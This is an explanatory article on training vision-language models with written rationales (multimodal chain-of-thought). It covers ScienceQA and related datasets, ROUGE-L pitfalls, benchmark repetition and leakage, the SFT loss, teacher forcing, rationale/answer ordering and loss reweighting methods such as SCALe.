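# Training vision-language models on written reasoning: supervised multimodal chain-of-thought

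## What it means to train a vision-language model on written reasoning

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. In the simplest case, developers train it to answer questions by giving it an image and a question, with the right answer as the target. Supervised multimodal chain-of-thought training adds to that target the written reasoning that leads from the image and question to the answer. The aim is for the model to write such reasoning itself for images and questions outside its training data.

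A school physics question from ScienceQA shows the parts of a training example. *Learn to Explain* (Lu, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) introduced ScienceQA, a dataset of about 21,000 multiple-choice science questions. *Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses this question as its running example.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Image | Two magnets, with the north pole of one nearest the south pole of the other |
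| Question | Will these magnets attract or repel each other? |
| Context | A hint explaining that "attract" means pull together and "repel" means push apart |
| Options | (A) attract, (B) repel |
| Rationale (condensed) | Find the two poles that lie nearest each other. One is north and one is south. Unlike poles attract, so these magnets attract. |
| Answer | (A) |

The *rationale* is the written intermediate reasoning that accompanies an answer. This one came with the dataset, which makes it a *gold rationale* rather than one that a model generates. *Chain-of-thought* (CoT) is step-by-step reasoning that a model writes out while answering, and it is multimodal when the input includes images. The reasoning may still be plain text, as it is here, although the survey *Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also counts systems that place images inside the rationale.

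*Rationale-augmented data* consists of training examples that each contain an image, a question, a rationale and an answer. Without the rationale, the magnet item would train *direct answering*, where the model outputs only "(A)". When rationales are included, a *one-stage* system uses a single model to write the rationale and answer in one pass, while a *two-stage* system uses one model to write the rationale and a second to read it and answer. Sometimes another model, usually a larger one, writes the training rationales. It is called the *teacher*, and the model being trained is the *student*.

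The magnet question can't be answered from its wording alone. If the picture showed two north poles together, the answer would be (B). A model could still pick (A) because it has learned to favor that answer, and attach a sensible paragraph about poles. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which the stated rationale determines the answer, and a correct answer with a correct rationale does not establish it.

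### How an image reaches the language model

A language model works on vectors (lists of numbers), one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). It needs pictures in the same form. A vision encoder, a network trained on images, divides the picture into patches and computes vectors that describe them. A projector then converts these vectors to the length the language model takes. *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (2026) describes this chain of encoder, projector and language model as the common arrangement. Designs differ in where they combine the image vectors with the text.

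Zhang and colleagues used an encoder-decoder, a language model in which one network reads the input and another writes the output. Their vision encoder, which they left unchanged during training, turns an image into 145 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. A learned matrix resizes them. Call the resized image vectors V and the text encoder's vectors T, one for each token of the question, and let d be their common length. An attention step compares every text vector with every image vector and gives each text token a weighted average of the image vectors that match it best:

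A = softmax(T Vᵀ / √d) V

A gate then mixes the two sources, with learned matrices W₁ and W₂:

λ = sigmoid(W₁T + W₂A)

F = (1 − λ) · T + λ · A

Each entry of λ lies between 0 and 1. Where it is near 0, the text vector stays almost unchanged, and where it is near 1, visual information replaces the text. The decoder generates its output from the fused vectors F, one per text token, so any information it gets about the magnets comes through vectors tied to the words of the question. For questions with no picture, zero vectors replace the image features.

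Most current VLMs use only a decoder. The image vectors become "visual tokens" in the same sequence as the text tokens, and a single network reads the whole sequence and continues it. It needs no separate fusion step because its attention layers let each new word draw directly on the visual tokens and on every word already written. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a recent example in which a small two-layer network merges each 2 × 2 block of image features into one visual token, cutting the number of visual tokens to a quarter. The model also adds features from three depths of the vision encoder to the first three layers of the language model, giving the language model a second source of fine visual detail.

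This difference matters when comparing results across years. A 2023 encoder-decoder may misread a picture because it lacks visual information that a 2026 decoder can access at every step of its reasoning.

### Training, prompting and scoring

Pretraining sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, usually by training the model to predict the next token in a very large and general dataset. Qwen3-VL starts from an existing language model and vision encoder. Its developers first train only the network that connects the two, on about 67 billion tokens of captions and similar material, and then train all the parts together on roughly 2.1 trillion more tokens.

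Fine-tuning continues from there on a smaller, more specific dataset. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the developer supplies a target text, and training changes the weights to raise the probability the model assigns to it. For the magnet item, the target would be the rationale and the answer. Prompting does not change the weights. The user puts an instruction or a few worked examples in the input, and these influence the model only while they remain there.

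*Reinforcement learning* (RL) trains a model on its own sampled outputs, each scored by a reward such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training makes outputs with higher rewards more likely, without giving the model a rationale to copy.

Accuracy is the percentage of multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly. Random guessing would score 50% on two-option questions like the one about magnets, and the human participants in ScienceQA's baseline scored 88.4% on its test set. Accuracy doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning, which many early papers scored with *ROUGE-L*, a measure of word overlap between a generated text and a reference on a scale from 0 to 100. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It then divides the length of that series by the length of each text and takes the harmonic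 mean of the two fractions.

The magnet item shows that a rationale can score high on ROUGE-L and still reach the wrong conclusion. Zhang and colleagues print the rationale that a version of their model without image features generated for this item. It follows the gold rationale almost word for word, but it puts a south pole where the gold text has a north pole, and so concludes that the magnets repel. The gold rationale has 46 words, the generated one has 47, and they share 42 in order, which gives a ROUGE-L of about 90. The high score comes from the boilerplate around the one fact in question, so ROUGE-L measures whether a model has learned the style of a dataset's rationales but is a poor measure of whether its reasoning is right.

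### Three ways to obtain a rationale

SFT is only one way to get a model to write out its reasoning. Wang and colleagues sort the methods into three groups by how the rationale is produced.

*Prompt-based* methods ask the model for written reasoning without training it to produce it. The prompt may contain a simple instruction to think step by step about the text and the image, or a few worked examples that include their reasoning. This approach is flexible and uses few resources, so it suits developers who lack the computing power for training.

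*Plan-based* methods have the system explore several lines of thought as it answers. One of them, MM-ToT, generates candidate steps, scores them from 0 to 1 and searches the resulting tree for the best. In another, Blueprint Debate on Graph, one agent argues for a proposed answer, another argues against it, and a moderator draws the conclusion.

*Learning-based* methods put the rationales into the training data so that the model learns to produce them. Of the three groups, this is the one that works by changing the model's weights, and it includes supervised multimodal chain-of-thought. The division is not entirely strict, since Wang and colleagues classify PARM++ under planning even though it trains an image generator to check its own intermediate results.

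The groups can also be combined. A model trained on rationales can still be prompted, and it can use *self-consistency*, which means sampling several chains of reasoning for one question and taking the majority answer. *From Perception to Reasoning* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a later survey, therefore organizes the field by stage. It separates training from answering time and divides training into SFT alone, RL alone, and SFT followed by RL.

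### From prompting large models to training small ones

Training on written reasoning is older than the phrase "chain of thought". Researchers had trained language models on worked solutions to mathematics problems since at least 2017, but good rationales were expensive to collect. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, avoided this expense by writing eight worked examples by hand and putting them in the prompt, without further training. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this more than doubled the score of the largest GPT and PaLM models. To check whether the extra length alone could explain the gain, they had the models print a row of dots before answering, and the models scored about the same as with no reasoning.

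The gains appeared only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote chains of thought that Wei and colleagues called "fluent but illogical", and scored lower than when they answered directly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists chain-of-thought prompting among the techniques that start to help only at that scale. Many researchers took this figure as the minimum size for this kind of reasoning.

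The experiments had tested only prompting, in text-only models of that period, and left open what a small model might do after training on good chains. For text, this was answered by the end of 2022. Magister, Mallinson and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, had the 540-billion-parameter PaLM write solutions to GSM8K problems and fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on the correct ones. The T5 model reached 21.99% accuracy, compared with 8.11% when fine-tuned without the reasoning. When an external calculator corrected its arithmetic, it reached 38.21%, so a good part of the remaining error was in arithmetic. The student remained far behind its teacher, which scored 56.9%, but it had gained from writing out its steps despite being well below the supposed minimum size. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) proposed much the same procedure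 at about the same time.

Images made the problem harder because a small model had to read a picture correctly before it could reason about it. Lu and colleagues had fine-tuned a language model on ScienceQA's explanations, with a caption in place of each image. Zhang and colleagues used the image features themselves. Their models had under one billion parameters, small enough to fine-tune on consumer graphics processors, but they still cited the 100-billion-parameter figure as the obstacle to overcome. Most of the early work on supervised multimodal reasoning starts from their method, Multimodal-CoT.

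In 2026 the practice is routine, but it is seldom a model's only training. Among VLMs with openly documented recipes, SFT on reasoning traces (the current name for long written rationales) commonly comes before RL. *A Survey on Post-Training of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) calls this pipeline common and explains that RL can be unstable when the starting model does not yet reason reliably. Qwen3-VL's developers fine-tune on long chains of thought, then train on the outputs of stronger teachers, then apply RL. *MMVistaReason* (2026), published in October, also uses SFT and then RL. It compares its models with other reasoning VLMs as small as 4 billion parameters, so the old minimum model size no longer holds. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), from the same month, stronger teachers write the traces for SFT, and RL then works on the student's own attempts. Some developers instead skip the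 supervised stage and begin with RL, and *Mage-VL* (2026) reports better average results across 24 image benchmarks when the supervised stage before RL uses text-only reasoning.

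## What counts as a rationale, and where annotated ones come from

The text that accompanies the answers in training data may be a worked solution from a school exercise, one sentence from a crowd worker, or a paragraph of textbook material that would suit many other questions.

A rationale must give grounds that bear on the particular question and connect them to the answer in steps a reader can follow. If the question depends on a picture, at least one of the grounds must come from the picture. *M3CoT* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2024) defines a rationale more formally as a series of steps, S₁ to Sₘ, and the answer as the option with the highest probability given those steps. Some steps follow from the text and the earlier steps alone, while others also need the image. The paper calls reasoning multi-step and multimodal only if at least two of its steps need the image.

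### Texts that resemble a rationale

For the magnet question, the neighboring kinds of text might look like this:

| Kind of text | Example |
|---|---|
| Caption | Two bar magnets lie end to end. |
| Lecture | Every magnet has a north and a south pole. Unlike poles attract and like poles repel. |
| Rationale | The nearest poles are north and south. Unlike poles attract, so these magnets attract. |
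| Exploratory trace | Both near poles look like north, so they repel. Wait, the label on the right is S. Then they attract. |

A caption describes the picture without regard to the question, so it may leave out the fact needed to answer it. In *A-OKVQA*, Schwenk, Khandelwal and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 questions about everyday photographs it could not see, giving it either a human-written caption or a human-written rationale. It chose the right option 45.40% of the time with captions and 56.74% with rationales, although some of the rationales name the answer.

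A lecture supplies general knowledge for a whole class of problems. The one in the table applies to any question about two magnets, so it can't determine whether these two attract.

A justification is harder to distinguish from a rationale because the two can be worded identically. The writer of a justification already knew the answer and looked for reasons to support it, so those reasons may not have been enough to find it. The human-written rationales in A-OKVQA are justifications in this sense, but researchers still train models on them as rationales.

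A long exploratory trace contains a rationale along with attempts that the model abandoned. In the table, the false conclusion that the magnets repel is harmless because the next sentence corrects it. Penalizing every false sentence would therefore judge such a trace too harshly. *MME-CoT* (2025), a benchmark for VLM reasoning, separately evaluates whether each step is valid and free of invented content, and whether each reflection moves the model toward the right answer.

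### Hard cases

An explanation can be true and still irrelevant. "Magnets attract objects that contain iron" is correct but has no bearing on whether these two magnets attract each other, so it is not a rationale for (A). Lu and colleagues had crowd workers assess model-written explanations for ScienceQA separately for relevance, correctness and completeness. The workers judged 88.5% of GPT-3's explanations relevant and 78.8% correct, but only 65.2% met all three conditions. GPT-3 received a caption in place of each picture. In one published example, it picked the right answer but wrote an irrelevant explanation because the text it received lacked the necessary visual detail.

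The reasoning given for a correct answer still counts as a rationale if one step is false, because the definition depends on the text's function rather than its truth. How much the error matters depends on whether the conclusion relies on it. For example, a model that reads north as south and south as north on the magnets' labels will still correctly conclude that they attract. A filter that checks only the final answer would let this example into a training set, and a model trained on it would learn from a misread picture.

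A list of image regions is not a rationale, because it shows where the evidence is without connecting it to an answer. *Visual CoT*, a dataset of 438,000 question-answer pairs, marks the key region for each question with a box, but only about 98,000 of the pairs also have detailed reasoning steps.

### ScienceQA and its repetition

Lu and colleagues built ScienceQA from the exercises of IXL Learning, an online platform for schools. They downloaded the problems, used rules to split each into its parts, removed faulty and duplicate items, and shuffled the answer options. The dataset covers natural science, social science and language from grade 1 to grade 12, and is sorted into 379 skills, such as identifying the countries of Africa. About 10% of the items are at high-school level, and just over half have only two answer options.

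| | Number | Share of all items |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 21,208 | 100% |
| With an image | 10,332 | 48.7% |
| With neither an image nor a text context | 7,188 | 33.9% |
| With a lecture | 17,798 | 83.9% |
| With an explanation | 19,202 | 90.5% |
| Distinct questions | 9,122 | |
| Distinct lectures | 261 | |

Only the explanation fits the definition of a rationale, although many researchers train on the lecture and explanation together. Fewer than half of the items have a picture, so an average score over the whole dataset largely measures how well a model reads text.

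Lu and colleagues split the items at random, with 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. Because the dataset is so repetitive, a random split puts very similar items in both the training and test sets. Each lecture accompanies 68 items on average, and *SCITUNE* (Horawalavithana, Munikoti and colleagues, 2023) notes that the training and test sets share their lectures.

The totals also give an estimate of how many test questions repeat the wording of a training question. If a wording occurs n times, a test item with that wording has no match in the training set only if the other n − 1 items all fell outside it, which has a probability of about 0.4ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over the n items gives n × 0.4ⁿ⁻¹, which is never above 1. With 9,122 wordings among 21,208 items, at most about 43% of test questions should therefore have new wording, and at least 57% should have exactly the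 same wording as a training question. This is an inference from the totals and the random split, not a count of actual matches, and questions with the same wording may still have different pictures or options.

The repetition makes ROUGE-L easy to inflate. The average lecture has 125 words and the average explanation 48. A model that identified the type of question, copied the lecture for that type exactly and added 48 words of nonsense would still score about 72. UnifiedQA, the language model that Lu and colleagues fine-tuned, scored 71.4. GPT-3, which was given only two worked examples, scored 32.3. Yet human raters judged 56.9% of UnifiedQA's explanations to be relevant, correct and complete, a smaller share than for GPT-3.

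It is less clear how much the repetition raises accuracy. *Retrieval Meets Reasoning* (Tan, Wei and colleagues, 2024) added to each prompt the three training items most similar to the test item, with their rationales and answers. Without further training, accuracy rose from 58.08% to 91.75% for Google's Gemini and from 70.86% to 78.52% for the open model LLaVA-1.5. One would expect these gains if the test set contained near-copies of training items, but the examples also show a model what form its answer should take, which may account for part of Gemini's gain. Lu and colleagues had tried something similar with GPT-3, choosing examples of the same skill as the test question, and found no benefit over random ones.

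A training experiment suggests a modest effect. Song, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, added 2,000 ScienceQA training items to the data used to tune LLaVA-1.5, and the model's test accuracy rose from 61.4% to 64.3%. When they added 1,340 test items instead, accuracy rose to about 70%. Training on related questions thus helped much less than training on the test questions themselves, though the 2,000 items are less than a sixth of the training set. The 2.9-point gain also combines familiarity with the question types and actual learning of science.

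Researchers have measured such overlap more directly in text-only question answering. *Memorization vs. Generalization* (2021) cites a finding that 28–34% of test questions had paraphrases in the training data. It also cites experiments in which models did significantly worse when the training and test sets shared no question templates. Splitting ScienceQA by skill, so that the test set contained only skills absent from training, would test whether multimodal models also do worse without such overlap.

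### What GPT-3 gained from gold rationales

Lu and colleagues also tested how much a perfect rationale could raise accuracy. They put the gold lecture, the gold explanation or both into GPT-3's prompt with the test question and asked for the answer.

| Set-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No gold text, GPT-3 gives only the answer | 73.97% |
| No gold text, GPT-3 gives the answer and then writes a lecture and explanation | 75.17% |
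| Gold lecture in the prompt | 73.59% |
| Gold explanation in the prompt | 94.03% |
| Gold lecture and explanation in the prompt | 94.13% |

The rise from 75.17% to 94.13% comes almost entirely from the explanation. The lecture alone did not help, which suggests that GPT-3 either had already learned the general science or could not apply it to the specific question.

A ScienceQA explanation commonly ends by stating the answer. The one for the magnets concludes that they attract, which is option (A), and one about a baby opening a cabinet door concludes that the force is a pull, also the correct option. GPT-3 needed only to match the last sentence to the list of options. Lu and colleagues present its 94.13% as an upper bound and conclude that better explanations would improve a model's answers, but the score may come more from reading the stated answer than from reasoning.

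Schwenk and colleagues tried to separate the two by hiding the answer. They tested GPV-2, a VLM they had fine-tuned on A-OKVQA, on that dataset's multiple-choice questions. It scored 53.7% without rationales, 67.2% with gold ones, and 58.3% when a placeholder replaced the answer throughout the gold rationales. About a third of the gain therefore remained, 4.6 points out of 13.5. This figure is rough, because a synonym can still reveal the answer, and removing the answer may also remove information that has nothing to do with leakage. It also can't be applied to ScienceQA, whose explanations are four times as long. Still, the result is good reason to doubt that most of GPT-3's 19 points came from following an argument.

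### Rationales from crowd workers

The 24,903 questions in A-OKVQA are about photographs but require knowledge that is not in them. For example, one question requires a model to infer from the kind of cart an old man is using that he has trouble walking. Each question has four options and a set of free-form answers. Schwenk and colleagues took more care than Lu and colleagues to avoid repetition. When a worker wrote a question, the interface displayed the five most similar ones in the database, and other workers then screened the new question. More than 37,000 questions failed the checks.

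Schwenk and colleagues collected the rationales last. They gave workers the question and its options and asked them to explain, in one or two simple sentences, why a particular answer was correct, including any facts about the world that the picture did not show. Each question has three rationales because one answer can have several good explanations. The rationales average 11 words and usually supply a missing fact rather than a chain of steps.

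Two earlier datasets also contain human explanations. VQA-X adds justifications to questions from VQAv2, which mostly concern the attributes of objects, counts and activities. Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR) is far larger, with about 290,000 questions on 100,000 movie scenes and rationales of 17 words on average. Its questions are mainly about what people are doing and why, and many are alike, such as "What is going to happen next?" Schwenk and colleagues measured how varied each dataset's rationales are by the average distance between their sentence embeddings. VCR scored 0.80, VQA-X 0.82 and A-OKVQA 0.88.

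### M3CoT and the room that is left

By 2024 the best fine-tuned models scored well above ScienceQA's human baseline of 88.4%, and Chen and colleagues asked whether this meant the models had mastered multimodal reasoning. They inspected 20% samples of several datasets by hand and found that only about 8% of ScienceQA required more than one step of reasoning from the image, compared with 21% of A-OKVQA and 4% of VCR.

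The M3CoT dataset starts from ScienceQA and removes most of it. Its creators dropped every item without a picture. Three experts then read the remaining items with the picture hidden and voted on whether the text was enough to work out the rationale. This step eliminated at least 30% of the items with images. Next, they discarded rationales of fewer than two steps, and experts kept only items that required at least two looks at the picture. They also removed items with the same question and nearly identical images.

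To replace what they had lost and to cover new subjects, Chen and colleagues added mathematics problems rendered as images and commonsense questions that a language model wrote from descriptions of visual clues. They found that many of ScienceQA's explanations were poorly expressed and some did not address the question, so they had GPT-3.5 rewrite them and human annotators correct the results. M3CoT's rationales are therefore partly machine-written. The dataset has 11,459 questions, and its rationales average 10.9 steps, compared with 2.5 in ScienceQA.

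The larger Multimodal-CoT model, which exceeds 90% on ScienceQA, scored 48.73% on M3CoT after fine-tuning on it. OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 62.60% when prompted to reason step by step, while humans scored about 91%. Newer models have closed much of the gap to humans, at least on the parts of M3CoT that cover social science and social commonsense. According to *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (CoCoT)* (2025), OpenAI's o1 scored 81.40% and Gemini 3.0 Flash 81.76% on those parts without any instruction to reason step by step. Adding that instruction lowered o1's score by 15 points.

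ScienceQA leaves almost no room for improvement. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) reports a score of 96.7% for InternLM-XComposer2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues measured 86.82% for a model of that name, so the test set-up can change a score by more than the few points that remain. Models can also answer many of the questions without the picture. In the same 2024 paper, at least six of eight text-only models answered correctly on 57.2% of the questions. Luck explains some of this but not most of it, since eight independent guessers would do as well on only 14% of two-option questions.

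Prior exposure also makes high scores harder to interpret. When Song and colleagues shuffled the answer options, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell by 5.3 points on ScienceQA's training items and 2.4 points on its test items, which suggests that the model had seen some of them in their original order.

Researchers now find ScienceQA more useful for testing what models can answer without seeing the pictures. *Look on Demand* (2026) selected 232 of the harder ScienceQA questions, all with pictures and from grades 8 to 12, and gave them to Qwen3-VL-8B without the pictures. The model answered 57.33% correctly from the question and options alone, and 68.10% when it also had the written hint.

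## What the training objective rewards, and why the order of reasoning and answer matters

Let X be everything the VLM reads (the image, question, options and any context), and let the target text consist of a rationale R and an answer A. SFT raises the probability of the target text whether or not the reasoning in it is valid. Whether R can affect A depends on which comes first.

### The loss, token by token

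Call the tokens of the target y₁ to yₙ. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the input and the tokens before it. The probability of the whole target is the product of these probabilities, a formula that Zhang and colleagues use for rationales and answers alike:

p(Y | X) = p(y₁ | X) · p(y₂ | X, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | X, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Training should make this product as large as possible. A product of a hundred probabilities is a tiny number, so developers work with its negative logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. This sum is the SFT loss:

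L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | X, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gives it probability 1, 0.69 if the probability is 0.5, and 4.6 if it is 0.01. Developers often divide the sum by n to get an average per token. With or without this division, all tokens within a target have the same weight, so in the magnet item "north" counts as much as "the".

The probability of the target also splits at the border between rationale and answer. If the rationale comes first, the model learns these two factors:

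p(R, A | X) = p(R | X) · p(A | R, X)

If the answer comes first, it learns these:

p(R, A | X) = p(A | X) · p(R | A, X)

Both products equal the same joint probability, so a model that had learned the joint distribution perfectly would answer equally well in either order. A real network learns only the factors for the order it trains on, and some factors are harder to learn than others. To learn p(A | X), the network must get from the input to the answer with no written steps in between, whereas for p(A | R, X) it can build on results it has already written down.

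The order matters when the model answers because most language models write from left to right, and each token can depend only on the tokens before it. If the answer comes first, the rationale comes too late to change it and can help only during training, by changing weights that the model also uses to answer. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) compares left-to-right models with masked diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked text and can fill in its positions in any order. The left-to-right models lost much of their accuracy when the prompt asked for the answer first, while the diffusion models largely kept theirs. The loss therefore seems to come from writing left to right rather than from the answer's position in the text.

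### One written rationale out of many

A question usually has several good rationales. If a model reasons before it answers, its overall chance of giving answer A adds up over every rationale it might write:

p(A | X) = Σ_R p(R | X) · p(A | R, X)

*Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) presents this sum and distinguishes it from the probability the same model assigns to A when it answers directly. The SFT loss uses only the term for the rationale in the dataset.

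Suppose that a partly trained model divides its probability for the magnet question as follows. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Rationale | Chance that the model writes it | Chance of the right answer after it |
|---|---|---|
| R₁: The nearest poles are unlike, and unlike poles attract. | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| R₂: Only like poles repel, and these are unlike, so they attract. | 0.45 | 0.98 |
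| All others, mostly false | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The model answers correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.902. If the dataset contains R₁, the loss is −log(0.45 × 0.98) = 0.82, and nearly all of that loss comes from the chance that the model would have used other words.

Suppose training moves all of R₂'s probability to R₁. The loss falls to 0.13, but accuracy stays at 90.2%. If training instead moved the 0.10 from the false rationales to R₂, accuracy would rise to 98% and the loss would stay at 0.82. The loss measures how closely the model imitates one text, so it can fall a long way without a gain in accuracy. Datasets with several rationales per question, such as A-OKVQA with three, reduce this effect because the objective rewards each of them.

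*Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) maximizes the probability of the correct answer summed over possible rationales. It treats the rationale as unknown, samples candidates from the model, and trains the model on those that lead to the right answer.

### Training on true prefixes

Each term of the loss depends on the true preceding tokens, even where the model would have written something else. This is called *teacher forcing*, which is unrelated to teacher models. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), developers use it because it keeps training stable and, since the whole target is known in advance, lets the computer process every position in parallel. Its drawback is *exposure bias*. The model must continue from its own text when it answers, but it was never trained to continue from its own mistakes.

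*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) measures this problem in a multimodal student model trained to match a teacher's token probabilities. On 1,000 held-out examples with responses of more than 100 tokens, it adds up how far the student's probabilities diverge from the teacher's at each token, once with the true text as the prefix and once with the student's own text. The gap between the two totals widens as the text grows longer.

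Small error rates could matter more as rationales get longer. If each step is right with probability 0.98, errors are independent, and the model never corrects one, the chance that all steps in a 20-step rationale are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. With the same accuracy per step, the chance is about 80% for 10.9 steps, the average in M3CoT, and 95% for 2.5 steps, the average in ScienceQA.

Both assumptions are doubtful. A model that corrects half of its errors has an effective reliability of 99% per step, which raises the figure for 20 steps to 82%. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors are far from independent, because a transformer can look back over everything it has written. As evidence, it cites error rates that fall at certain points in a text and the success of voting over several samples. If errors simply accumulated, it argues, more samples would produce more failures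 rather than a more accurate majority.

Dependence on earlier steps can also be harmful, since one wrong step may lead to the next. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that a model trained only on true prefixes does not detect errors in its reasoning and keeps building on them. It has not been trained to write the tokens that would correct them. Gold rationales such as ScienceQA's contain no such corrections because they go straight to the answer. Exploratory traces, with their "Wait" and second attempts, do contain them, which may be one reason they make useful training data.

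The length of the training chains also matters. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (2026) analyzes simplified models that learn from worked traces of gradient descent, a method that reduces an error step by step. Some learned the underlying rule and could apply it for more steps than they had seen in training. When models learned the rule only partly, their error at answering time either stayed bounded or grew with the number of steps, sometimes exponentially. When models had little context, longer training chains could make long runs worse before the model recovered the full rule.

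True prefixes can also hide what a model has failed to learn. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) summarizes work by Bachmann and Nagarajan on this problem. If the true text already contains an important early decision, the model can predict the easy tokens after it without learning to make that decision. Similarly, once the prefix of the magnet rationale states that a north pole lies next to a south pole, the model can complete "poles that are different attract" without using the image. Only the words "north" and "south" require the image, and they are a small part of the target.

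ScienceQA's explanations often end by stating the answer, so a model trained on correct rationales can learn p(A | R, X) by copying the conclusion. When the model later writes an incorrect rationale of its own, it is likely to copy the wrong conclusion.

One remedy, *scheduled sampling*, starts training with true prefixes and gradually replaces them with the model's own output. Reinforcement learning avoids the mismatch because it trains on text the model sampled.

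### How little of the target is the answer

In ScienceQA, lectures average 125 words, explanations 48, and answer options 4.4. In a training target with all three at these lengths, the answer makes up about 2.5% of the words, or 8.5% without the lecture. Every token has the same weight, so most of the training signal goes into reproducing the text around the answer.

A short segment can affect training more than its share of the tokens suggests. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training*, measured this in a task where a VLM first transcribes a drawing of a graph and then solves a coloring puzzle on it. The transcription accounted for 2.2% of the tokens and 1.3% of the loss, but 8.5% of the size of the gradient, which determines how the weights change. It still had far less effect than the reasoning.

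Perek, Wiesel and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Thinking*, propose a way to restore the balance between reasoning and answer. They report that in Vision-R1, a set of machine-written reasoning traces for image questions, the reasoning is on average 150 times longer than the answer. Their method, SCALe, first computes the average loss per token separately for each part, so that length no longer matters. It then combines the two averages:

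L = w · L_reasoning + 1.0 · L_answer

The weight w falls smoothly from 1.0 at the first training step to 0.5 at the last, following a cosine curve. If τ is the current step and T the total number of steps, then:

w(τ) = 0.5 + 0.25 · (1 + cos(πτ/T))

With standard SFT, the answer would carry less than 1% of the loss weight in such data. Under SCALe, it carries half at the start of training and two-thirds at the end. The marker that closes the reasoning counts as part of the answer, which trains the model more strongly to stop reasoning and answer.

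Perek and colleagues fine-tuned three VLMs on the parts of Vision-R1 drawn from science questions (6,593 examples) and from IconQA, a dataset about diagrams (15,241 examples). They also ran RL starting from each resulting model.

| Model and test set | SFT | SCALe | SFT, then RL | SCALe, then RL | Outputs with no answer, SFT | Outputs with no answer, SCALe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 7B, ScienceQA | 80.17% | 82.60% | 80.86% | 83.39% | 4.76% | 2.78% |
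| LLaVA-1.6 7B, IconQA | 67.47% | 68.25% | 68.21% | 69.17% | 2.54% | 0.32% |
| Gemma 3 4B, ScienceQA | 85.77% | 85.92% | 85.18% | 86.37% | 2.93% | 2.08% |
| Gemma 3 4B, IconQA | 64.80% | 65.83% | 64.33% | 67.80% | 2.20% | 1.68% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, ScienceQA | 85.00% | 85.52% | 85.08% | 85.82% | 2.33% | 1.54% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, IconQA | 71.38% | 71.91% | 74.26% | 75.58% | 0.58% | 0.53% |

SCALe improved on SFT in all six cases, and in five of them it also beat SFT followed by RL, in about a seventh of the training time. Most of the gains over SFT are small, and Gemma's gain on ScienceQA is only three of 2,017 questions. Part of the improvement comes from models finishing their output more often. LLaVA gained 2.43 points on ScienceQA, while the share of its outputs with no answer fell by 1.98 points. In one published example, the output of a Gemma model after standard SFT goes back and forth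 between A and B without ever giving a final answer.

The separate averages and the falling weight each seem to contribute a little. With w fixed at 1.0, Qwen2.5-VL scored 85.18% on ScienceQA, about a third of the way from standard SFT's score to the full method's. Perek and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on the answers alone, so these experiments do not show whether the rationales helped.

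Rebalancing has a much larger effect when the neglected part of the target is hard to produce. Wu and colleagues trained two models with 2 billion parameters on the graph puzzle and on pictures of Sudoku grids, using 2,000 examples for each task. After standard SFT, the models solved between 0.8% and 10.6% of the test puzzles. Giving more weight to the transcription raised this to between 14.6% and 21.0%, and weights that adjusted automatically during training raised it to between 19.0% and 25.0%. A moderate increase worked best, because too much weight on the transcription weakened the reasoning. On three benchmarks outside the puzzles, the automatic weights improved scores by 3.3 points on one and 1.3 points on another, and made no difference on the third.

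The contrast with SCALe is probably due to how hard the short segment is. One misread digit makes a Sudoku solution wrong, but choosing an option is easy once the rationale contains the conclusion.

### Experiments on order

Lu and colleagues tested the order of rationale and answer on ScienceQA, as did Zhang and colleagues. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced the LLaVA models, also tested it there, using a larger model that takes the images as input. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, trained three small language models on each of three sets of text-only commonsense questions. The last row of the table gives their averages over the nine combinations of model and question set.

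| Model | Data | Direct answering | Rationale first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, prompted | ScienceQA with captions | 73.97% | 51.5–60.6% | 73.6% |
| UnifiedQA, 223 million parameters | ScienceQA with captions | 70.12% | – | 74.11% |
| FLAN-Alpaca, about 200 million | ScienceQA, text only | 81.63% | 69.32% | 69.68% |
| LLaVA, 13 billion | ScienceQA with images | – | 90.92% | 89.77% |
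| GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B | Commonsense questions | 64.9% | 69.9% | 73.2% |

GPT-3's scores for the two orders come from 1,000 test questions, while its score for direct answering comes from the full test set. UnifiedQA also needed less data when the target included rationales. Trained this way on 40% of the training set, it matched the version trained on the full set to answer directly.

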